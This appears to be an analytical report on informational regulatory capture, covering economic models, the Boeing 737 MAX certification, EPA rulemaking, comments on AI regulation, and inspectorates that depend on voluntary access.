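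Each of the three options is best for some levels of accuracy. The figures below are the principal's surplus after paying the regulator, assuming the study still costs 0.1 and there are no bribes.

| Firm's accuracy | Regulator's accuracy | No regulator | Tolerated capture | Costly independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 20.00 | 19.94 | 19.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 20.00 | 20.07 | 20.06 |
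| 0.60 | 0.75 | 20.00 | 20.07 | 20.83 |

In the top row, neither source is good enough to be worth paying for. In the bottom row, the regulator's own study is so much better than the firm's analysis that it is worth the larger reward. That reward is also smaller than in the other rows, because when the gap in accuracy is wider, the principal can more easily tell from the results whether the regulator did its own study or forwarded the firm's analysis.

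In Agrell and Gautier's earlier model, the firm always supplied a slightly inferior analysis. They changed this in the version published in 2017, which Pflüger (2020) restates in *Soft regulatory capture*. With some probability x, the firm supplies an analysis no better than a coin toss, and otherwise the regulator does its own study. The main result is still that the principal tolerates capture over a range of accuracies.

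The example comes out differently if x is one half. The principal's information is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but the regulator now saves the cost of a study only half the time, so a smaller reward is enough to make it do the work. The expected payment becomes μR·m/(μR − ½), or 0.35, and independence leaves the principal with 20.41, well above what tolerance leaves. Pflüger concludes that a firm does better to supply reasonably good analysis all the time than worthless analysis some of the time, because consistency makes capture more expensive for the principal to prevent.

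### Why a competent regulator gets better information from the firm

Any information about its costs reduces a low-cost firm's profit, so the firm would prefer to send nothing. In the example, sending its own analysis reduces its profit from 8.00 to 7.33. It does so only because the regulator might otherwise produce a better analysis, which would reduce the profit to 4.95. The principal therefore has to keep paying 0.1 to a regulator that does no studies. Without the payment, the regulator would have no reason to investigate, so the firm would no longer need to supply an analysis to prevent an investigation.

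A firm that can choose how accurate its analysis is will therefore make it just accurate enough that an independent study isn't worth its cost. The accuracy required depends on what the regulator could do on its own. The table gives the result for the example, assuming that the study always costs 0.1 and that the principal knows roughly how reliable industry analysis is.

| Regulator's accuracy | Firm's chosen accuracy | Low-cost firm's expected profit | Principal's surplus after payment |
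|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 (worthless) | 8.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 7.33 | 20.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 5.91 | 20.42 |

A regulator with an accuracy of 0.65 is too inaccurate to be worth rewarding, so the firm can safely send nothing useful, and the principal does without a regulator. If the regulator's accuracy is 0.75, the firm has to raise its own to 0.67. The regulator doesn't carry out a study in any of these cases, but its ability to do one determines how much the principal learns. If a government cut its regulator's technical staff because they "only review industry submissions", the submissions would probably get worse.

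### Testing the assumptions

The mechanism depends on the principal not being able to judge an assessment's quality. If it could recognise the firm's work, it would refuse to pay for it. In practice, the principal can often partly judge quality, at least later. For example, anyone could compare the estimated cost of the vinyl chloride rule with what the companies spent, but only after the decision. Repeated decisions of the same kind are easier to check than a single one, because a pattern of errors builds up.

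Soft capture explains poor information better than slanted information. In the model, the firm's analysis is less accurate in both directions, so it is as likely to make a high-cost firm look low-cost as the reverse. The industry estimates in the US workplace cases, by contrast, were consistently too high. A principal that knows the direction of an error can adjust for it, as the wary regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model does, but nobody can correct for noise in a single report.

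Agrell and Gautier also assume that the regulator is the principal's only source, though unions, consumer groups, rival firms and academics may offer their own analyses. Agrell and Gautier cite a lobbying model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which competition between informed groups limits how far each can distort the facts. But a second group helps only if it wants the principal to be better informed. Pflüger cites a result from Laffont and Tirole in which environmentalists who oppose a polluting firm increase its rent. Like the firm, they want to keep the principal uninformed, because an uninformed principal orders less output, which reduces pollution.

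The original model assumes that nobody checks the regulator's work afterward. Agrell and Gautier suggested an outside auditor in the published version, and Pflüger works out the consequences. The auditor doesn't need to know the firm's costs, only whether the regulator did its own work, which it could perhaps find out by asking for the data and calculations behind a report. Suppose that an audit costs 0.2, has a 50 percent chance of catching a regulator that forwarded the firm's analysis, and leads to a fine of 0.5 if it does. The principal then has to audit 40 percent of reports, so that the expected fine (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) equals the 0.1 that the regulator would save by forwarding. The audits cost 0.08 on average and leave the principal with 20.58, compared with 20.07 if it tolerates capture.

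Pflüger finds that audits have a further advantage over rewards for accuracy when the firm often supplies worthless reports. This finding is doubtful because the advantage arises only from counting fines as income for the principal, even though the audits are supposed to have deterred every regulator from doing anything that would incur a fine. The basic case for audits does not depend on this further advantage.

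The principal can audit less often when it deals with the same regulator repeatedly. A regulator that earns a little more than its costs each year, and would lose its post if caught, has more at stake than the fine. If the lost income added another 0.2 to the penalty, the principal in the example could cut its audits from 40 to about 29 percent of reports. Pflüger therefore recommends keeping the same regulator for a long time, but acknowledges that the model leaves out the familiar worry that regulators grow closer to a firm the longer they deal with it.

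Pflüger also examines regulators who dislike passing off someone else's work as their own. If they are paid only for delivering an analysis, they still forward the firm's as long as the discomfort is worth less than the cost of a study. If their pay depends on results, the discomfort lowers the reward they need to do the study themselves. In the example, discomfort worth 0.05 halves the expected payment to 0.35, and independence becomes the principal's best option.

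Some principals can refuse to deal with high-cost firms. They then need no regulator, because a low-cost firm gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one. In the example, refusing would leave the principal with only 16.00, because it would lose all the output of high-cost firms. The option therefore makes sense only where such firms are rare or their product is dispensable, and a government can hardly use it against the only electricity network in a region. A principal that cares about the firm's profits as well as the public's welfare, perhaps because it wants campaign support, values accurate information less, so it employs a regulator less often and is less willing to pay for independence.

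Pflüger knew of very few attempts to test any of this with data. The support for the model comes from case studies, and some of those Agrell and Gautier offer fit it better than others.

### Workplace standards and grid rules

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has relied heavily on "national consensus standards", which trade and professional associations write for their own members. Its limited resources gave it good reason to accept ready-made rules. Agrell and Gautier report that between 1971 and 2004 the number of workers it protected rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. A foreword to Noble's *Liberalism at Work* (1986), a history of the agency, describes its funding as tenuous from the start and open to political attack by business.

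The agency moved its staff from technical analysis to inspections and kept what Agrell and Gautier call an "analyst in being", a capacity to do its own studies that served mainly as a threat. The cost overestimates extended beyond rules on dangerous substances to rules on grain handling, mechanical power presses and powered platforms for building maintenance.

The arrangement resembles soft capture in that an underfunded agency accepted free analysis from the firms it regulated. Agrell and Gautier tentatively believe that the industry's estimates became more accurate over the years. This fits badly with their model, in which estimates should improve when the regulator becomes more capable, because OSHA was moving people out of analysis. We can also learn little from the case about payment for reports, because OSHA writes the rules itself instead of advising a principal that does.

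The Swedish case is closer to the model because the government and parliament asked for independent work and did not get it. Sweden opened its electricity market to competition in 1996. Its energy regulator oversaw 180 local distributors, which served five million households under very different conditions. The government told the agency to regulate service quality as well as prices. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme written by the distributors' trade association, Svensk Energi, under which companies compensated customers for power cuts. Parliament later pressed again for independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal still drew on the structure and compensation amounts of the industry's scheme.

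This shows that an industry's draft can shape a rule even after the principal objects. But customers may not have been worse off. Agrell and Gautier don't estimate what the right compensation would have been, and an independent study might have produced similar amounts.

The other European example is the technical code for connecting national electricity grids. The law gave responsibility for the code to a new agency of energy regulators, which was due to start work in March 2011. The grid operators' association began drafting in July 2009, 20 months earlier. By the time the agency had any staff, writing a code from scratch would have meant discarding work the association had already done at no cost to the agency.

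### Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification in the United States goes further, because the regulator, the FAA, openly authorises a manufacturer's employees to do part of its work. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of a plane from the 1960s, on 8 March 2017 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The committee's *Final Committee Report*, which staff of its Democratic majority published in September 2020, blamed both Boeing and the FAA.

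Under the FAA's delegation system, engineers on Boeing's payroll acted as the agency's representatives. They reviewed test plans and judged whether parts of the design met the safety rules. The FAA kept the final decision and could reserve any item for its own staff, but during the project it handed most of the detailed certification work to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment of new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

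Boeing added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS automatically pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and correct it within about four seconds.

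Boeing had evidence against that assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA agreed.

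In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the plane's tail surface in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Other Boeing employees had told a different group at the FAA about the change. Boeing had a financial motive to avoid a simulator training requirement, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required such training.

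Parts of this history match soft capture closely. The FAA accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions because it was short of the time and specialists needed to test it, and no official needed a bribe to do so. Congress, the political principal, knew about delegation and had repeatedly encouraged it, most recently in a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. In the model's terms, Congress had chosen tolerated capture. Unlike in the model, nobody had to pass Boeing's work off as the FAA's, because the arrangement was public.

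Concealment explains the most serious failures better than the FAA saving effort does. The ten-second response in a simulator session was hard information, which an outside expert could have verified. Boeing withheld it from a regulator that had no reason to suspect it existed, as in Dye's model of disclosure. If the FAA had asked a few more questions, it might still not have learned about the response. But the delegation made concealment easier, because some of the people whose duty was to inform the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

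The FAA's conditions for letting the MAX fly again in November 2020 are unusually direct evidence of what it would have decided with better information. It required MCAS to compare two sensors, limited how often the software could activate, and made simulator training compulsory, though public pressure after two crashes surely affected these decisions as well. Missing information cannot explain some of the FAA's other decisions. After the first crash, the FAA knew how MCAS worked, and its own analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

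In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses both concealment by manufacturers and the FAA's habit of accepting Boeing's analysis. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the plane without a pilot's direct input, and face penalties for knowingly withholding the information. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves the people who act on its behalf inside a manufacturer, and the company may not interfere with their work.

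The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. An expert panel required by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had made retaliation against these engineers harder, but that managers could still influence their pay and their risk of being laid off. In 2019 the FAA took back the final safety approval of each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these approvals again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. Because the FAA still inspects some planes itself, it can compare its findings with Boeing's, which gives the company more reason to be accurate.

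## When evidence is too complex or too voluminous to check

Boeing kept its simulator result from the FAA. A firm can also sway a regulator while disclosing everything, if the evidence is too complex for the regulator's staff to understand or there is too much for them to read. Economists have modelled the problem of complexity for banks, and legal scholars have studied the problem of volume mainly in US environmental rules.

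### Arguments that the regulator cannot follow

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) describes a bank that tries to talk its regulator out of stricter rules. A good bank has an 80 percent chance of staying out of trouble, and a bad bank has a 20 percent chance. The bank knows which type it is, but the regulator knows only that half of all banks are good.

Stricter regulation costs society 4.4, whether the bank is good or bad. A crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Leaving a good bank alone therefore has an expected cost of 2 and leaving a bad one alone a cost of 8, so the regulator would like to be strict only with bad banks. If it learns nothing more, it will be strict with every bank, because leaving an unknown bank alone has an expected cost of 5. To avoid stricter regulation, a bank has to raise the regulator's belief that it is good from 50 to 60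 percent, where the expected cost of leaving it alone (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8) is exactly 4.4.

The bank looks for arguments as if it were drawing balls from an urn. A green ball is an argument against stricter regulation, such as a reassuring stress test, and a red ball is an argument for it. The share of green balls equals the bank's chance of success, so four in five are green for a good bank and one in five for a bad bank. The bank puts red balls back and keeps drawing until it gets a green one, which it shows to the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how many draws it took.

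Each ball also carries a number between 0 and 1 for the complexity of the argument. The bank's sophistication is 0.7, so it can use only balls numbered 0.7 or lower. Suppose for now that the regulator understands every argument. It accepts only those with a complexity of at least 0.432, to make acceptable arguments scarce. About 27 percent of balls fall between 0.432 and 0.7. A good bank needs about five draws on average to find a green ball in that range, and a bad bank needs about 19.

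Each draw costs money, and some banks pay more than others. Escaping regulation is worth 20 times the average cost of a draw, so 99 percent of good banks find it worthwhile to search for an acceptable argument, but only 66 percent of bad banks do. As a result, 60 percent of the banks that present an acceptable argument are good, which is just enough to persuade the regulator. If the regulator accepted arguments of any complexity, 94 percent of bad banks would search, and an argument would raise its belief that a bank is good to only 52 percent.

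Even this fully competent regulator gains nothing from the conversation. The banks it leaves alone have an expected cost of 4.4, the same as if it had regulated them all. Hakenes and Schnabel note that it might do better by committing in advance not to listen, but that it cannot ignore a persuasive argument once it has heard one.

Suppose that half of all officials have a sophistication of only 0.5, and that the bank cannot tell which kind it faces. If the weaker officials admit their limits, they can ask for simpler arguments, numbered between 0.232 and 0.5. That range is as wide as the original one, so the same banks find it worth searching, and decisions are just as good despite the officials' limited expertise.

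The harm begins when officials hide that they cannot understand an argument. An official who wants to pass for an expert has to accept the same arguments as experts do, including those above 0.5 that the official cannot understand. A bank that draws a red ball numbered between 0.5 and 0.7 can now show it in the hope that the official is bluffing, because a bluffing official will accept it, while an expert will see that it is an argument for regulation. A bad bank draws such balls about twice as often as it draws green ones it could use.

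The minimum complexity falls to 0.327 in this case. Experts catch the banks that are bluffing, and the banks that still bring a genuine argument are slightly more likely to be good, so the experts can require less complexity. The paper's formulas give the following results.

| | Official who follows every argument | Official who bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Good banks left alone | 99% | almost 100% |
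| Bad banks left alone | 66% | 95% |
| Share of good banks among those left alone | 60% | 51% |
| Average cost per bank | 4.4 | 4.9 |

An official who bluffs does worse than one who regulates every bank without hearing from any of them. The problem also grows as the bank becomes more sophisticated. Once the bank's sophistication reaches 0.94, the weaker official cannot understand any argument that the experts would accept.

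Capture in Hakenes and Schnabel's model depends partly on officials demanding complex arguments when simple ones would be just as informative. The model treats all the arguments a bank can produce as equally good evidence and equally hard to find. As a simplification, it places the range of arguments the regulator accepts at the complex end, which is harmless when the regulator understands everything. But if the regulator accepted only arguments numbered below 0.268, acceptable arguments would be just as scarce, and the weaker officials could follow every one. Real regulators may well demand complex arguments, perhaps because following a difficult one makes an official look capable, but the model includes no reason for them to do so.

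### Whether officials would rather approve than admit confusion

Hakenes and Schnabel attribute the bluffing to officials' career concerns. Future employers pay officials according to how capable they seem. An expert would either accept the bank's argument or refute it, so an official who regulates the bank without doing either reveals a lack of expertise. If the official approves the bank instead, employers can't tell whether the official has that expertise.

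The example shows how strong this temptation is. The employer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the official is an expert. After an approval, that probability falls only to about 48 percent if the bank survives and 43 percent if it fails. If the official instead admits confusion, it falls to zero. A failure does little damage to the official's reputation because experts also approve many bad banks. Of the banks that experts approve, 44 percent fail, compared with 49 percent of those that bluffers approve, so the employer can't learn much from a single case about whether the official is an expert.

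Officials usually have more choices than they do in the model. They can ask for a simpler explanation, consult a colleague or say that the argument did not convince them, all without admitting incompetence. If an agency routinely sent difficult submissions to outside reviewers, most of the embarrassment of not understanding them would disappear. A major bank failure may also hurt an official's career more than it does in the model, although an official who approved what everyone else was approving has an excuse.

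The paper contains no direct evidence that officials bluffed. Hakenes and Schnabel say only that when banks began to use their own risk models, supervisors may well have been unwilling to admit how far behind the banks they were. Martin Hellwig, the economist from whom they took the phrase "capture by sophistication", thought instead that regulators were so impressed by the banks' techniques that they lost sight of the banks' private interests. Job security might make bluffing officials willing to admit what they have missed, but it would not help officials who are too impressed to know they have missed anything.

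Officials may also approve arguments they do not understand because rejecting them is more work. If officials must give written reasons for a rejection, they have to understand the argument first. Supervisors in Germany accepted risk estimates that banks had set too low, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

### When only the industry has the expertise

An agency can also lean towards the industry even when no official is afraid of looking foolish. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, Nolan McCarty attributes this to the agency's need for the industry's knowledge.

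Suppose a government can ban a new drilling method, allow it without rules, or regulate it. Compared with a ban, no rules would leave the public worse off by 5, and the best possible rule would leave it better off by 10. Only the industry knows how to write a workable rule, and it explains only the lenient ones, which are worth 4 to the public. An honest regulator will choose a lenient rule because it is better for the public than a ban or no rules. An outsider who compares that rule with the best possible one will think the regulator gave away more than half of the possible benefit.

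Whether relying on the industry is informational capture depends on what it would have cost the regulator to learn more. If independent engineers cost 3, hiring them lets the regulator adopt the best rule for a net benefit of 7, which is 3 more than the lenient rule provides. If they cost 8, the net benefit is only 2, less than the lenient rule's 4, so the lenient rule is the best available. The two cases look the same from outside because in both the regulator adopts a rule that the industry explained to it.

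McCarty's account also implies a different remedy from the one for bluffing. In the drilling example, only easier access to expertise would help. Protecting officials' careers would change nothing, because nobody is concealing ignorance.

### More material than anyone can read

A regulator may understand every page it receives and still receive too many to check. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that US law encourages this excess. She uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a decision, on purpose or not, through an excess of information. This report calls that information overload, to distinguish it from informational capture in general.

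To make a rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, and then publishes a final version. The agency must by law consider everything it receives, but nobody who sends in material has to condense it or pay for the time the agency spends reading it. Courts protect themselves better from excess material. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments, and trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste time.

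Courts make the problem worse. A company can generally sue over a rule only if it commented on the proposal, and judges tend to disregard complaints that lack detail. Its lawyers therefore include every argument they might later need, with documents to support each one. Agencies have a similar reason to write too much. Congress asked them for a "concise general statement" of the basis for each rule, but judges object only when the statement contains too little. Wagner (2011) describes a case in which the record ran to more than 10,000 pages and the appeals court complained that it was a "sump" of unfiltered material.

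Groups with less money are the first to give up. For example, a health charity whose only toxicologist has 1,000 hours a year to comment on rules could cover 20 rules if each record took 50 hours to master, but only four if the records grew to take 250 hours each. The charity also benefits less from taking part, because donors find it harder to care about a chimney monitor's sampling intervals than about cancer. Some groups drop out halfway through for this reason.

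Without a well-informed opponent to point out which of a company's claims are trivial or wrong, the agency has to sort them alone. It also knows that any lawsuit will probably come from the industry. Wagner expects this one-sided pressure to affect some of the officials' choices, especially when they are short of time, but does not claim that they give in on every point.

The argument holds even if the agency's staff are determined to protect the public and each company's lawyers do only what careful lawyers do. In the urn model, by contrast, a bad bank knowingly shows the wrong ball to an official who is protecting a career.

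Firms can deliberately overload regulators with information. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a 1978 book on regulatory strategy by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam. They write that if an agency asks for a damaging document that a company cannot lawfully withhold, the company's best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". They also suggest dividing up information inside the company, so that a witness can testify truthfully without knowing the harmful parts.

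### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner and colleagues tested these ideas on 90 rules, nearly all the limits the EPA set on toxic air pollution from large industrial sources between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA had to base the limits for other plants on what the cleanest ones achieved, so it needed detailed knowledge of how the plants worked. The agency also had a reputation for resisting bribes, job offers and cosy relationships, so these are less likely to explain any influence industry had on the rules.

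Law students counted the EPA's contacts with outside groups using the agency's log for each rule. They then read the agency's summary of the significant comments on each proposal and recorded whether the agency had weakened, strengthened or refused to change the rule.

| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
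| Share of formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The public's side was slightly better represented than the table suggests. State governments averaged nine informal contacts with the EPA before each proposal. In a sample of 35 rules, the states disagreed with one another, but most of those that took a clear position wanted more protection.

The average proposal drew comments on 22 significant issues, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule. The agency turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The correlation between industry comments and weakening changes was 0.56.

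That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because weakening changes were also more common where public interest groups had sent more comments, and those groups were very unlikely to have asked for weaker rules. A more likely explanation is that contentious rules attract comments from every side and contain more that the agency might change. The coding was also unreliable. Two students who coded the same changes in favour of public interest groups had an agreement score of 0.36, far below the usual standard of 0.75, and they could not reliably tell major changes from minor ones.

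Some of the findings fit the overload explanation well. Public interest groups were absent from most of the technical work. An industry-friendly administration does not seem to explain the result, because in a preliminary comparison the EPA was more inclined to weaken rules in response to industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush.

Other findings suggest that the EPA had too little information. Besides the 84 informal contacts, the average rule involved another 86 exchanges in which the EPA had formally asked companies for information, and more than 20 studies that it commissioned from contractors. The EPA also started more than a third of the informal correspondence. Because it was asking for material, it was at least partly in the position McCarty describes.

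Wagner and colleagues also did not measure how long or technical the record for each rule was, so they cannot show that the volume kept public interest groups away. The groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on rules that major newspapers covered and 1.4 on the rest, so they may have put their effort where the public was paying attention. But most of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, and the groups' involvement may have attracted the reporters.

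Environmental groups did influence the timing of the rules. The EPA issued 73 percent of them under a court-ordered deadline, and Wagner and colleagues believe that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. Such a suit is cheap because the group only has to show that the agency missed a date set by Congress. The suits may also have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the companies that already have the data, and the groups that sued were often not there to check what the companies said.

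The threat of lawsuits over the content of rules is harder to assess. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that the courts reviewed only 8 percent of the 90 rules. Such a threat can influence an agency even if no one sues, but this figure doesn't show how much the agency had to fear.

### Comments on AI regulation

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the evidence that different groups send to US agencies about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. After they removed duplicates, extra attachments and comments shorter than two pages, 2,664 remained. Businesses were the largest group, with 709.

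Tran and colleagues used a language model to find every source a comment cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government publications and websites. Because longer comments cite more sources, they compared groups at the same comment length.

| Who commented | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
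|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those were websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies. Companies may therefore be leaving the documented arguments to their associations. If so, the figures for companies alone understate what industry supplies.

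Companies were also not unusual in citing their own work, which more than half of all commenters did at least once. Just 38 commenters (13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) produced 55 percent of these self-citations. Of the research that businesses cited from their own work, 64 percent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities, though Tran and colleagues present this comparison only as a lead for further research.

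The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is evidence against the simple picture in which companies bury agencies in scientific references, but it is a much weaker test of Wagner's argument, which concerns the total amount of material. Comparing comments of equal length removes one of the main things that would make a record overwhelming, and the study also left out supplementary attachments, where much of the bulk may lie. It also could not cover meetings and calls before a proposal, where the imbalance in the EPA study was greatest.

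A lack of citations can also be a problem. An official can look up a published article but usually cannot check a company's unsupported statement about how its own AI system behaves. Such statements are soft information, and a short comment full of them might mislead an agency more than a long one with footnotes. Tran and colleagues did not examine what the citations were for or whether they affected any decision. Many of the 40 proceedings had not led to a rule that they could have compared with the comments.

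### Whether detailed comments make rules better

A long technical comment may be what an agency needs. An EPA official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that without the industry's help the agency would be taking rules from textbooks, and that those rules would be "ridiculous". For example, a proposed rule might require a filter that clogs at the temperatures in a real furnace. In the EPA study, removing that requirement would count as weakening the rule, even though nobody would be worse off.

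Most of the findings on the 90 air pollution rules fit this reading as well as overload. If companies know most about their plants, they will have the most contact with the agency, send the most comments and obtain the most changes. Even the EPA's greater reluctance to strengthen rules than to weaken them can be explained without capture. An agency that substantially changes a proposal has to invite comments again, and dropping a requirement is less likely to trigger this than adding one.

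More useful evidence comes from research on whether agencies respond to the content of comments or their volume. Tran and colleagues describe a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The paper also cites research finding that mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly identical letters, have little measurable effect on final rules. But volume can still matter. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues have shown that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and a thousand pages of engineering data take an official far longer to review than a thousand identical letters.

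Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect themselves in court. These findings seem to support Wagner's argument that the duty to answer everything takes up agencies' time, but weaken the argument that groups gain control of a rule by making an agency write long replies. Several studies by Yackee and colleagues, however, have found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, which doesn't settle whether the businesses were right.

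None of these studies compared similar rules with and without a well-funded opponent who had read the whole record, which would be a better test. Most of industry's successful requests should still succeed against such an opponent if they were sound, but many should fail if they had succeeded because nobody checked them.

Even such a test would miss influence that comes before an agency publishes a proposal. A corporate official told Coglianese about spending nine months on a complete draft regulation, based on the company's design and operating practices. The company submitted the draft, 300 pages with supporting data, before the EPA had really begun work on the rule. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". Comparing the agency's drafts can't measure that impact, because the company's draft came first.

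## When cooperation can be withdrawn: candid reports against future access

The EPA will write its air pollution rules whether or not companies help, but other public bodies see only what a firm agrees to show them. They rely on voluntary access to a site, product or data, which the firm has no legal duty to grant and can end. Such a body may understand all the evidence and have time to read it, yet still treat the firm leniently to keep its access.

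A firm's managers don't have to threaten to withdraw access for inspectors to worry about losing it. Inspectors can see the risk themselves if they know that a harsh report would annoy the managers and that the managers can stop inviting them. The managers may have no plan to retaliate and may never learn that the inspectors were worried. Anyone who later looked for evidence of capture might not find even a conversation about losing access.

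### Four ways to go easy on a firm

An inspectorate that visits a chemical plant once a year at the owner's invitation might find that a safety valve sticks. It could soften its report by calling the valve "an area for further attention". The softer wording does limited harm if the report also gives the test results, because an engineer will see what they mean.

The inspectorate could instead keep the harsh wording but delay publication. If the plant's insurer sets its terms in March, even a blunt report published in June cannot affect them. The inspectorate can easily excuse the delay because checking facts with a firm takes time.

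The inspectorate could also skip a test it expects the plant to fail, such as setting off the alarms at night when few staff are on duty. It would then have no bad result to soften, but it would not know how serious the problem was.

An inspectorate may also avoid asking for more access because it fears losing the plant owner's goodwill. Maintenance logs might show that a valve has stuck for years, but the inspectorate may never request them. The owner could then truthfully say that it has never refused a request.

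Outsiders can detect softer wording by comparing drafts, and delay by comparing dates. A missing test is much harder to notice, and a request that nobody made usually leaves no record. A study of published reports will therefore tend to miss these omissions, even though they leave everyone knowing less than softer wording or delay does.

### What candour costs

A simple calculation shows how strong the pull of future access can be. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published model. Suppose that each future round of access is worth A, that the inspectorate values each round at 0.9 times the one before it, and that a critical report raises the chance of permanent exclusion by 0.3. All the future rounds together are worth

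0.9A + 0.81A + 0.729A + … = (0.9 / 0.1) × A = 9A,

so the expected cost of candour is 0.3 × 9A, or 2.7A. The inspectorate will publish in full only if it thinks that doing so is worth more than 2.7 rounds of access.

The inspectorate loses much less by reporting candidly if exclusion is temporary, or if it can learn part of what it needs from other sources, such as former employees, accident records or its own laboratory.

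| How long exclusion lasts | Cost of candour with no other source | Cost if other sources supply half of what access does |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 2.70A | 1.35A |
| Five rounds | 1.11A | 0.55A |
| Two rounds | 0.51A | 0.26A |
| One round | 0.27A | 0.14A |

If full publication of a report is worth 1.5A, the inspectorate will publish in every case in the table except the one where exclusion is permanent and there is no other source. In that case it will soften the report. Impatience also favours publication, because an official who values each round at only half the one before, perhaps because retirement is near, loses just 0.3A even if exclusion is permanent.

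An inspectorate that cares only about safety will reach the same answer if A is the benefit to the public of what it learns on a visit. Its report has still moved towards the firm's interest if it would have published a harsher one if its access had been secure. But the public may be better off with a mild report every year than with one harsh report and then nothing, just as it may be better off with a lenient drilling rule than with a ban.

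That argument has a weakness, because access is worth less to the public if the inspectorate never reports candidly on what it sees. Suppose every visit turns up something to criticise, and that a softened report carries no risk of exclusion but is worth only a fraction s of a candid one. Softening every report then yields 10sA, counting the current round. Candour every time yields V, where

V = A + 0.9 × 0.7 × V,

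because the inspectorate gets another round only 70 percent of the time. V comes to about 2.7A (that it matches the earlier figure is a coincidence). The inspectorate therefore does better to soften unless a softened report is worth less than 27 percent of a candid one. If exclusion lasts only one round, V rises to 7.9A, and softening pays only if the report keeps at least 79 percent of its value. The threat of permanent exclusion can thus make an inspectorate accept reports that tell the public very little.

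### What refusal costs the firm

Firms also benefit from inspections, because customers and insurers trust a good report from an inspectorate that could have written a bad one. A firm that shuts out its critics therefore makes later praise less convincing. Customers and insurers may also take the refusal as a sign of bad news, just as a wary regulator may assume the worst about a silent firm. A legislature that sees firms refusing inspections may make them compulsory.

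Whether a firm would end access depends on these costs. Suppose a candid inspection earns it 5 in trust each round and costs it 3 in repairs and embarrassment. Shutting the inspectorate out permanently would lose the firm 2 a round, or 18 in all if it discounts the future at the same rate. An inspectorate that knew this could report candidly without fear of losing access. If candour instead costs the firm 8 a round, ending access saves it 3 a round, or 27 in all. The firm would then keep cooperating only if it feared a larger loss, such as a 30 percentage point increase in the chance of a law that would cost it 100.

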